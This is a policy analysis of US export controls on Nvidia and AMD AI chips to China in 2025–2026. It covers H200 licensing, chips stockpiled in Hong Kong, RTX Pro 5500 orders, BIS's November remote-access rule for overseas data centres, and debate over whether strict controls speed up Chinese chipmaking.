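Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its similar MI325X, if the US government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. The H200 qualifies easily because it uses the H100's processor, whose TPP is just under 16,000.

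BIS attached conditions. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Buyers must screen their customers and guard against misuse by remote users. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that a company can't ship more than half as many of a given chip to China as it sells in the United States.

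The chips also have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, which lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation the day before the rule took effect. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the new policy, arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

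Licences took longer, and in March officials were still considering a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). TrendForce reported that by mid-May they had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, and had let Lenovo and Foxconn act as distributors. Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips.

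### What Beijing allowed

Chinese companies wanted the H200 from the start. Catenaa's *ByteDance and Alibaba Interested in Buying Nvidia H200 Chips* relays a December 2025 Reuters report that the two companies were keen to place large orders if Beijing approved. But in the preceding months, the Chinese government had barred technology companies and government-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

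Beijing then changed its position several times. Customs officers blocked the H200 in January, and two weeks later the government conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import it, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Officials also discussed requiring companies to buy some domestic chips as well, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training, but Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference.

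The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Regulators told companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

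The table below shows how much the companies and the two governments differed. Most of the figures come from The Next Web and a Reuters report of 6 November, republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders, January 2026 | about 2 million |
| Beijing's conditional approval for three companies, January | more than 400,000 |
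| Washington's limit for ten buyers, May | 750,000 |
| Possible total of Beijing's approvals, July | fewer than 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November | about 600,000 |
| Deliveries to each of several large companies by November | about 10,000 |

Washington's limit is 75,000 chips per buyer. The Financial Times later put it at 100,000, but The Next Web found no record that officials had raised the cap.

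Both Beijing and Washington delayed sales. Washington took five months to finish approving buyers, but after May Chinese companies had permission to buy far more than they received. In May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". The premise that China buys all the chips Washington allows is therefore wrong for the country as a whole, although Chinese companies would do so if Beijing let them.

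### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong?

Reuters' two sources said the 600,000 chips were awaiting shipment to the mainland, but Reuters did not identify their owner. Nvidia's accounts suggest that Chinese companies had paid for only a small part of them. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, the average price would have been only $4,000 each.

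At $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, the range Epoch AI used for the H800, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 to 95,000 chips, roughly the total if several companies had received 10,000 each. Earlier sales can't explain the rest of the Hong Kong stock, because Kessler told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s made mainly for Chinese customers. Much of the Hong Kong stock is therefore probably unsold and belongs to Nvidia or its distributors.

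This stock built up because the seller made chips for a market that it expected to open, and the market mostly stayed closed. Huawei, by contrast, owned the chips in its earlier stockpiles and could use them whenever it liked.

### What 600,000 chips would add

China's total compute is uncertain, but estimates by Epoch AI, ChinaTalk, and Patel and colleagues allow a rough count. The next table shows how many H100s would match the processing power of each group of chips, counting each smuggled chip as one H100.

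| Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| A100s from the two years before the controls | 62,000 |
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 |
| H20s | 207,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 | 140,000 |
| Huawei Ascends, 2024 and 2025 | 770,000 |
| Huawei Ascends, expected for 2026 | 880,000 |
| Total | about 2.2 million |

An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so 600,000 of them would raise this total by about 27 percent. The total excludes chips from other Chinese designers, chips smuggled since 2024 and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If these added the equivalent of 800,000 H100s, the increase would be 20 percent. But Ascends are harder to use than their specifications suggest, so a simple count understates the value of the H200s. A reasonable guess is an increase of 20 to 25 percent.

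That would be the largest legal addition of Nvidia compute since the controls began, nearly three times what China got from all its H20s. If Nvidia had been able to fill the January orders for two million chips, those chips would have almost doubled the total.

Mainland prices suggest how badly companies want H200s. One person told Reuters that by the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight of the chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Memory prices also rose worldwide in 2026, so Beijing's restrictions may not explain the whole increase. But a buyer who pays $110,000 per chip while 600,000 sit across the border is short of legal supply.

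### Why the chips are not in use

Beijing's import limits are the main reason, though companies can use the chips without bringing them to the mainland. Engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing could remotely run an H200 in a Hong Kong data centre. Chinese regulators have told companies that they can do this, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*.

Hong Kong doesn't have enough data centre capacity to run 600,000 H200s. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* reports installed capacity of about 581 megawatts. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 420 megawatts, or 72 percent of that capacity. The rest of the server hardware, cooling and existing customers would also need power. Some of the chips could run in Hong Kong, but most would have to go elsewhere.

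The supply has also stopped growing. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Her statement came a day after BIS issued its rule on remote access.

### What Washington can still do about them

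If Nvidia still owns most of the chips, Washington has a good deal of control. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence before delivery, and an American company has strong reasons to obey. Nvidia could sell the chips in other countries, though some of those sales would need permission and it might have to accept a lower price. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips are worth $18 billion, four times the charge Nvidia took for the H20 ban, so a sudden order that forced it to write them off would be expensive even for Nvidia.

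The US has less control over the chips once a Chinese company receives them. The favourable licence policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still refuses transfers of these chips within China by default, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). ByteDance could not lawfully pass its chips to an unapproved company. But American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an approved buyer could probably move its own chips from Hong Kong to the mainland without a new licence, unless the original licence named a location. BIS would need local cooperation to check where the chips went and could do little to recover them, so its main threat would be to cut off the buyer's future supplies.

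So Washington's best opportunity to act is before the chips change hands. If it waits until Beijing opens the border, its order might come too late, since trucks can take chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen in a few hours.

### Three million graphics cards

While the H200s sat in storage, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report from October, puts the price at about $11,400 per card. The card is for powerful desktop computers, not large data centres, but it is among the best Nvidia chips China can still buy without special permission.

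Nvidia told its partners they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested. That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Chinese customers ordered more than six million cards in total, but one source said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. Two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next data centre platform, from 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

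The companies planned to use the cards mainly for inference, and they already lacked the chips for it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites official figures showing that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026. An order this large still looks like stockpiling, and the companies had reason to worry about new controls, but a company that gets a tenth of the cards it ordered will probably install them at once.

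The companies' behaviour a year earlier also points to a shortage. They had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D, a similar card, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. Two of Reuters' sources said this hope had since faded. If fear of a ban had been the main motive, they would have had good reason to buy the RTX 6000D while they could.

The orders probably also exaggerate demand. When a supplier rations its output in proportion to orders, every customer has a reason to order more than it needs. A company that wants 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10 percent of its order has to order a million. Its competitors do the same, so the supplier fills an even smaller share of each order, and everyone has a reason to raise their orders again. Customers may also place the same order with several distributors and later cancel the extras.

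The three companies' real demand could therefore be anywhere from about 150,000 cards, if they had expected to receive 5 percent of their orders, to the full three million. Deposits would help narrow the range, because few companies would pay in advance for cards they didn't want, but Reuters reported the cards' list price, not how much the companies had paid. Cancellations in 2027 would be a sign of inflated orders, and cards piling up in warehouses a sign of stockpiling.

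Shortage and inflated ordering are the better explanations for now. Some buyers may also want a reserve, but Nvidia can't make enough cards for them to build much of one.

### What a ban on the RTX Pro 5500 would achieve

Nvidia plans to send out samples of the card in December 2026 and start commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. BIS could therefore ban the card by sending Nvidia a letter before Chinese companies receive many of them. Almost all of their six million orders would then go unfilled, even if the companies had long expected a ban.

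Once deliveries start, each month of delay in restricting the cards will let more of them into China, but far fewer than the order figures suggest. If Nvidia fills 5 to 10 percent of six million orders in 2027, China will receive 25,000 to 50,000 cards a month, or 150,000 to 300,000 during a six-month delay. If officials treated the orders as deliveries, they would expect three million cards in those six months, at least ten times as many.

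Banning the card would make the controls stricter. The card would help Chinese companies more with serving users than with training leading models. A ban would have to define the card by its performance, or Nvidia could sell a slightly different one.

### Do strict controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics of the controls say a company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can then spend the money on better chips. Huang made this case for years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market for the United States technology industry is a disservice", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He has also said the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market from 95 percent to zero.

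Huang had an obvious interest in making this argument. When he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of spending years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, was just as hostile. But Huang's motives don't make the argument wrong. The $2.4 billion in sales was only about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, though he hoped the market he was defending would become much larger.

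Chinese analysts make a similar case. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chen Jing, vice president of a Chinese technology research institute, said chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon could already do many inference tasks.

The same analysts were less confident about training. Xiang Ligang, another telecoms expert, said the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", given the cost of large training clusters. He said the most advanced lithography machines also remain a bottleneck. These admissions are more credible than the optimistic claims, because a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate China's weaknesses.

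The usual reply to the critics is that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. The H200 is strong evidence for this, because Beijing responded to a loosened American control by imposing limits of its own. In June 2026, while American licences were available, Beijing also drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200, according to a headline quoted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

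But this evidence comes from a government that had already seen three years of controls. Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within four months, so Beijing had good reason to expect that the United States might withdraw the H200 too. China has had a policy of replacing foreign chip suppliers since at least 2015, so the controls didn't create it, but without them Chinese officials might have pursued it more slowly.

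Companies respond to controls more directly. After the November rule on remote access, leading Chinese AI developers indicated that they would adopt Huawei and Alibaba chips faster, according to an Orient Securities report summarised in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. The brokerage thought that developers had begun to actively choose domestic chips instead of settling for them, but said that training advanced models on them remained a major challenge. The developers' response supports the critics, because these companies could already buy domestic chips before the rule and had preferred Nvidia's.

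### Domestic output in 2026

More demand helps Chinese chipmakers in the short run only if they can produce more. Huawei already sells all the chips it makes, and memory supply limits how many Ascend chips it can finish. A ban on Nvidia chips therefore mostly raises Huawei's prices at first. The extra money can pay for new factories and research, but those take years.

The evidence on output is mixed. The growth Epoch AI expects in Huawei's Ascend output depends largely on a chip model with slower memory. SMIC's total capacity grew about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, but that figure covers every kind of chip it makes, so it is a poor guide to AI chip output.

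An investment director quoted by Yicai Global cited market expectations that Huawei, which can now make tens of thousands of Ascend 950 and 960 chips a month, could raise output to over 100,000 and perhaps several times that. Epoch AI's estimates for the 950 models come to about 90,000 a month in 2026, so the low end would be only a small increase. The high end would matter a great deal, but investors were repeating it during a rally in chip shares, and the forecast doesn't include where Huawei would get the memory.

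Software is improving as well. DeepSeek has published its V4-Pro model for anyone to download, and an open-source project lists several Ascend systems that can run it. That makes it easier for companies to switch to Ascend, although it doesn't show how many have.

Suppose a ban keeps 600,000 H200s out of China each year. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, so by a rough calculation the ban would have to raise that output by 68 percent in the same year for China to end up with as much compute. That is very unlikely while memory is scarce. Over five or ten years, faster growth at Huawei could make up the loss, and then the critics would be right about the long run. Their argument is therefore stronger if the controls are supposed to last for decades than if the aim is a lead over the next few years.

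It also applies more to chips than to equipment. A chip ban gives Chinese factories more customers, while an equipment ban limits what they can make, so banning chips but not equipment helps those factories most.

### Does the split in China make speed less important?

An American ban on the H200 blocks fewer chips while Beijing is also keeping them out. Chinese companies ordered two million H200s, but if Washington had never allowed the sales, China would have had only about 70,000 to 95,000 fewer by late October. Banning the chip a month sooner would also have mattered much less than the demand for it suggests.

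Washington can't count on Beijing to keep the chips out. In January, Beijing went from blocking the H200 to approving more than 400,000 of them within two weeks, and the companies that want it are among the largest in China. If their models fall further behind, Chinese officials may decide that domestic chipmakers have had enough protection. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong make such a change more dangerous for Washington, because they could reach the mainland much faster than Nvidia could make new ones.

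Beijing also lets in the chips that help China most. Its July offer reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and left inference to domestic suppliers. The offer was for fewer than 200,000 chips, while companies had ordered two million. But 200,000 H200s would have nearly as much processing power as all the H20s China ever received, and they would go to developers who need them for new models.

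The case also suggests that a cap on purchases can limit stockpiling even when the government acts slowly. Chinese buyers had eleven months to anticipate that Washington might withdraw its permission, longer than they had before the H20 ban, but with a cap of 75,000 chips each, no company could legally have built a large reserve in that time. A cap also leaves exporters with some sales. It works only if officials can stop buyers from getting around it through other companies, and smaller quantities of H200s did reach the mainland through intermediaries in 2026.

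## Chinese use of chips held abroad and the rule of November 2026

Washington's cap on H200 purchases and Beijing's import permits apply to companies that take delivery of chips. A Chinese company can avoid both by renting computing time in a foreign data centre. Until November 2026, US law allowed this even for chips that the company could not legally buy. BIS then began requiring licences to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale. That should keep these data centres from adding chips, but BIS has much less power over the chips they already run.

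### Renting instead of importing

A company that rents chips sends its programs and data to the data centre over the internet and copies back the results, such as the file containing a model it has trained. The chips stay in the data centre, and its operator still owns them.

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export and fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

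BIS treated owning chips more strictly than renting them. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the agency's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did. For three years, then, a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to obtain an H100 but not to rent one from another company there.

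A company that rents chips abroad can't stockpile them, because it loses access when the contract ends or the law prohibits the rental. If it is warned of a cutoff, it can only finish as much work as possible beforehand. But renting makes a stockpile at home last longer, and that may be one reason ByteDance and Alibaba seemed calm after the H20 ban.

### How much compute comes from abroad

Smuggled chips are harder for Washington to deal with than rented ones because they end up inside China. They are also hard to count. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, but the top of the range was 45 times the bottom.

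The best evidence on renting is indirect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and ending H200 licences, would raise the American total in 2027 from 6 times the Chinese total to 12 times. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would have half the compute they would otherwise have.

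That share combines three sources and is a forecast rather than a count. Still, it suggests that chips bought legally before each ban provide only part of China's computing power, and that a government trying to limit that power can't ignore data centres in Malaysia or Singapore.

### Megaspeed and the stalled listing

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reports that Jensen Huang's ties to a Megaspeed executive led to more than $7 billion in Nvidia sales to China. Nvidia denies wrongdoing.

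Neither figure measures how many chips crossed the Chinese border. Spending all $7 billion on Hopper chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each would have bought 200,000 to 280,000 chips, which would have provided more compute than China gained from the A800 and H800.

According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly delayed adding Megaspeed to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. On 23 November 2026, about two weeks after the story broke, it added Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia to the list.

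If the reports are right, slow procedure did not cause BIS's delay. A listing needs no public comment and only a majority vote of the committee, so officials could have acted much earlier. They may have had reasons to wait, since suspicion isn't proof and a supplier's lawyer can contact an agency with useful information. The designation now restricts new deliveries to Megaspeed, but it doesn't bring back any chips that have already reached China.

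### What the November rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. In the table, "Chinese companies" means companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Hong Kong or Macau. The rule treats companies from other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.

| Situation | Requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, with case-by-case review | At once |
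| A data centre that starts providing that much after it has received its chips | Licence for the owner, operator or other party responsible | At once |
| A data centre that already provided that much before publication | Licence to continue | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has an American parent and the exporter meets reporting requirements | At once |
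| Qualifying shipments already on their way | Temporary relief from the new requirements | 30 days |

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 758 of them would reach it. They would be worth about $23 million at $30,000 each and draw roughly half a megawatt.

The final training run of DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, would take about five months on 758 H200s. If the compute for such runs has kept doubling every ten months, a comparable run in late 2026 would take about two years on the same chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for small models and experiments, but not enough to train a leading model at a competitive pace.

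The AI Diffusion Rule had set a looser limit for a different purpose. It would have let exporters send any one buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an ordinary licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s a year, whereas the new limit applies to the total in use.

Morrison Foerster explains that several data centres count as one if their operator links them to share work. BIS also narrowed the ways chip factories and packaging companies can show that a Chinese designer's chip is not restricted, because the TSMC dies had exposed a weakness in that process in 2024.

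The rule gives 90 days to data centres that were already serving Chinese companies, although Johnson describes the period as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Those data centres can keep running their chips during that time, but new deliveries for the same purpose need a licence immediately. Earlier rules had different grace periods, such as the HBM rule's, which allowed deliveries to continue for a month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks in that time.

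Chinese customers can still use the time to train a model. About 1,300 chips of the H200's class could complete V3's final run in 90 days, and the customer would keep the finished model, which is the only thing a renter can stockpile. The rule doesn't prevent this, and it formally removes the Diffusion Rule's separate control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

### Why BIS skipped prior comment

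Johnson reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to impose the rule without notice or comment. This is weak evidence that officials feared stockpiling, because in the same month BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relied on the same Act to keep another control suspended for two more months, which gave no one a reason to stockpile.

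The summary of BIS's remote-access rule gives diversion and threats to national security as the reasons for the controls, and does not mention stockpiling. The background describes the data centre licence as a "logical extension" of the existing ban on sales to Chinese companies. Those are good reasons for the rule, but they would have been just as good two years earlier.

The rule's timing looks political. BIS released it days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Huang. Work on the rule probably began earlier, though, since both The Information and Wiley call it long-awaited.

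BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Other parts of the government can evidently get a control issued when they want one, though BIS now has to enforce a rule it did not write.

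### Chips already installed

Export law normally applies when an item moves. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a new transfer within the country, so that the law also covers chips that stay in place. An operator that bought chips for Malaysian customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company therefore needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the operator took no part in the original sale.

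The rule is less forceful about data centres that were serving Chinese companies before it was published. They must get a licence within 90 days "or face future export restrictions". This gives operators that want Nvidia's next generation of chips a strong reason to comply, but those content with their present chips have less to lose, at least until those chips go out of date.

Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments. The main difficulty is that a data centre that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions could argue that BIS had told the industry remote access was outside its rules, and so can't treat past service as a violation. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing that position considerably without overturning it.

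This objection is strong against punishing companies for what they did before November 2026, but much weaker against requiring a licence from now on, since an agency can change its policy for the future. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and BIS may settle some of these questions in a later version.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Exporters and data centres have to identify their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. The licence requirement for new chips applies only when a company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so whether it applies depends largely on how carefully the company checks. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which covers chip controls in general, expresses doubt that officials can track AI chips at scale and notes that companies can work through affiliates and intermediaries.

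BIS has made that second problem harder to solve by suspending a rule that extended controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations. It introduced the rule in September 2025 and suspended it in November 2025, and its notice of November 2026 keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Until then, listing Megaspeed does not automatically restrict its affiliates in the way the rule provides.

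The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which select the products or videos each user sees, is another weak point. The rule exempts these systems because they pose less of a security risk. But the same chips can also train a language model, and the two uses look alike from outside the building.

The new licences for five countries are easier to check, because exporters apply before the chips leave. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat could persuade governments to inspect data centres more closely, but it could also annoy them, as American pressure over ASML has annoyed the Dutch. BIS needs these governments' help to learn what a data centre is being used for.

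### What an earlier rule would have changed

Operators and their Chinese customers had plenty of time to prepare for limits on data centres abroad. The Diffusion Rule showed in January 2025 that Washington was willing to impose them, 22 months before the new rule took effect. They had less warning of the new rule's details. Morrison Foerster says that companies had expected only some of the changes, and they had just three days between the text's release and its effective date.

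The case for acting earlier is strong here. If BIS had covered remote access in October 2023, when it restricted sales to Chinese subsidiaries, it could have stopped operators from installing large numbers of chips for Chinese customers, instead of arguing now about chips that are already running. The gap came from BIS's own published advice, so officials didn't need to foresee a new technology to close it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

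But each chip that Chinese companies rented during the delay hurt Washington less than a chip they bought would have. A rented chip stops helping its user when the operator cuts off access, whereas an H800 in Hangzhou works until it breaks. Had Washington acted sooner, some Chinese demand would also have moved from renting to smuggling, which leaves Washington with no operator to put pressure on. Chinese companies keep the models they trained and the experience their engineers gained in those three years.

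The 2023 rule was too narrow because it did not cover renting chips abroad, and BIS left that gap open for three years. Issuing the rule a few months sooner would not have closed it.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group describes two possible US policies. Under the transactional one, Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. Under the strict one, the administration and Congress enforce the restrictions on renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security made possible in January 2026. Rhodium considers each policy under both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

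A rough conversion makes its ratios easier to judge. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with less compute can match a rival's model after waiting for the cost to fall:

delay in months = 12 × ln(lead in compute) / ln 4

| Scenario | American lead | Chinese compute per 100 units in the US | Delay from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, transactional | 7 times | 14 | 17 months |
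| 2027, strict | 12 times | 8 | 22 months |
| 2030, transactional, slow Chinese growth | 5 times | 20 | 14 months |
| 2030, transactional, fast Chinese growth | 3 times | 33 | 10 months |
| 2030, strict, slow Chinese growth | 17 times | 6 | 25 months |
| 2030, strict, fast Chinese growth | 5 times | 20 | 14 months |

In 2027, Chinese companies have about 40 percent less compute under the strict policy than under the transactional one, a difference of roughly five months by this formula. Chinese factories can't make up much of that difference so soon.

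Under strict controls, fast growth in Chinese production cuts the American lead in 2030 from 17 times to 5, and Rhodium calls that growth the dominant variable. In the third column, however, fast growth adds 13 or 14 units to China's compute under either policy, and the strict policy removes about as many at either rate of growth. Washington's choice of policy therefore matters about as much as the growth in Chinese production, though this comparison is approximate because Rhodium's ratios are rounded.

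The figures also allow a test of the critics' claim that strict controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If the critics are entirely right, Chinese chipmaking grows fast under strict controls and slowly under open trade, and the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead until then, but China would own an industry that could keep growing, instead of renting chips from companies that Washington can instruct. If the critics are only partly right, strict controls leave the United States with a larger lead in 2030 than open trade does.

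Rhodium thinks Washington probably won't follow either policy consistently, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation. It argues that Washington must first stop smuggling and unregulated renting, whichever policy it prefers, because nobody will pay for licensed access while cheaper unlicensed access is available.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best public Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with a group of advanced economies around the G7 in AI models, but rates that group as dominant in chips and cloud computing. The rating for models measures overall competitiveness, so it can be accurate even if the most capable model is American.

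Either way, the gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute suggests. Rhodium's strict scenario starts from a sixfold lead in compute, for which the formula gives a delay of almost sixteen months. Chinese developers do better than that, probably because they can learn from published research and American models, and because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. For the same reasons, the formula probably overstates what tighter controls would achieve. However, comparisons of public models can understate the American lead, because American developers have stronger models that they haven't released.

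In *AI American Dream*, Feith expects compute to decide the race because developers increasingly need it for larger models and more experiments. He reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. His figures compare single chips, while Rhodium's 17-fold lead refers to total compute. The gap between chips makes slow growth in Chinese production more plausible, since Huawei would have to make many more chips to keep up.

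### Does automated research make months more valuable?

Advocates of faster controls have a newer argument based on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Rhodium Group describes this as a matter of degree. Leading developers have used AI for years to write code and make better use of their chips. Models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible, but they may be close.

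Anthropic and others who want tight controls think that reaching this point will take months, and that the United States has to use its lead in compute during that time. They think a delay could be decisive in 2027, although it would have been harmless in 2022.

For example, suppose each generation of models takes the leader 12 months and a rival follows the same path six months later. The rival is then never more than one generation behind. But if automated research makes each generation take half as long as the one before, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After 22.5 months the leader has finished all four, while the rival, still six months behind, has finished one.

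In that world, a loophole that stays open for six months could matter more than everything Chinese companies stockpiled in 2023. But the example assumes that the rival must repeat every step itself and that nothing stops the generations from getting shorter. If the rival can copy the leader's methods, it catches up sooner.

Huang and other critics of tight controls regard automated research as another step in AI's normal development. This reply is reasonable as long as some part of the work stays slow. Developers still have to run experiments on real chips, and factories need months to make new ones. If each generation of AI takes at least six months, a rival six months behind is never more than one generation behind, and a month of delay sets a developer back by about a month.

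But if compute is what keeps progress gradual, then compute matters a great deal, and Huang's reply argues against panic more than it argues for selling chips. It would justify selling them only if lasting Chinese dependence on American chips were worth more than the compute sold, and Beijing has spent the past year trying to prevent that dependence.

The disagreement also affects which controls matter most. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, Patel said the restrictions would help China win in the long run "unless AI does something in the short-term". If full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028, the chips Chinese companies can rent, smuggle or import now matter most, and Washington should close those routes quickly. If progress stays gradual into the 2030s, Chinese production becomes more important, and a few months' delay in restricting remote access does less harm than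 years of chipmaking equipment sales to China.

Anthropic's case is about safety as well as winning. Rhodium Group explains that if automated research is dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast American companies develop AI, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. A lead of five extra months would then give American developers time for safety work, but only if they actually slow down, which no export control requires.
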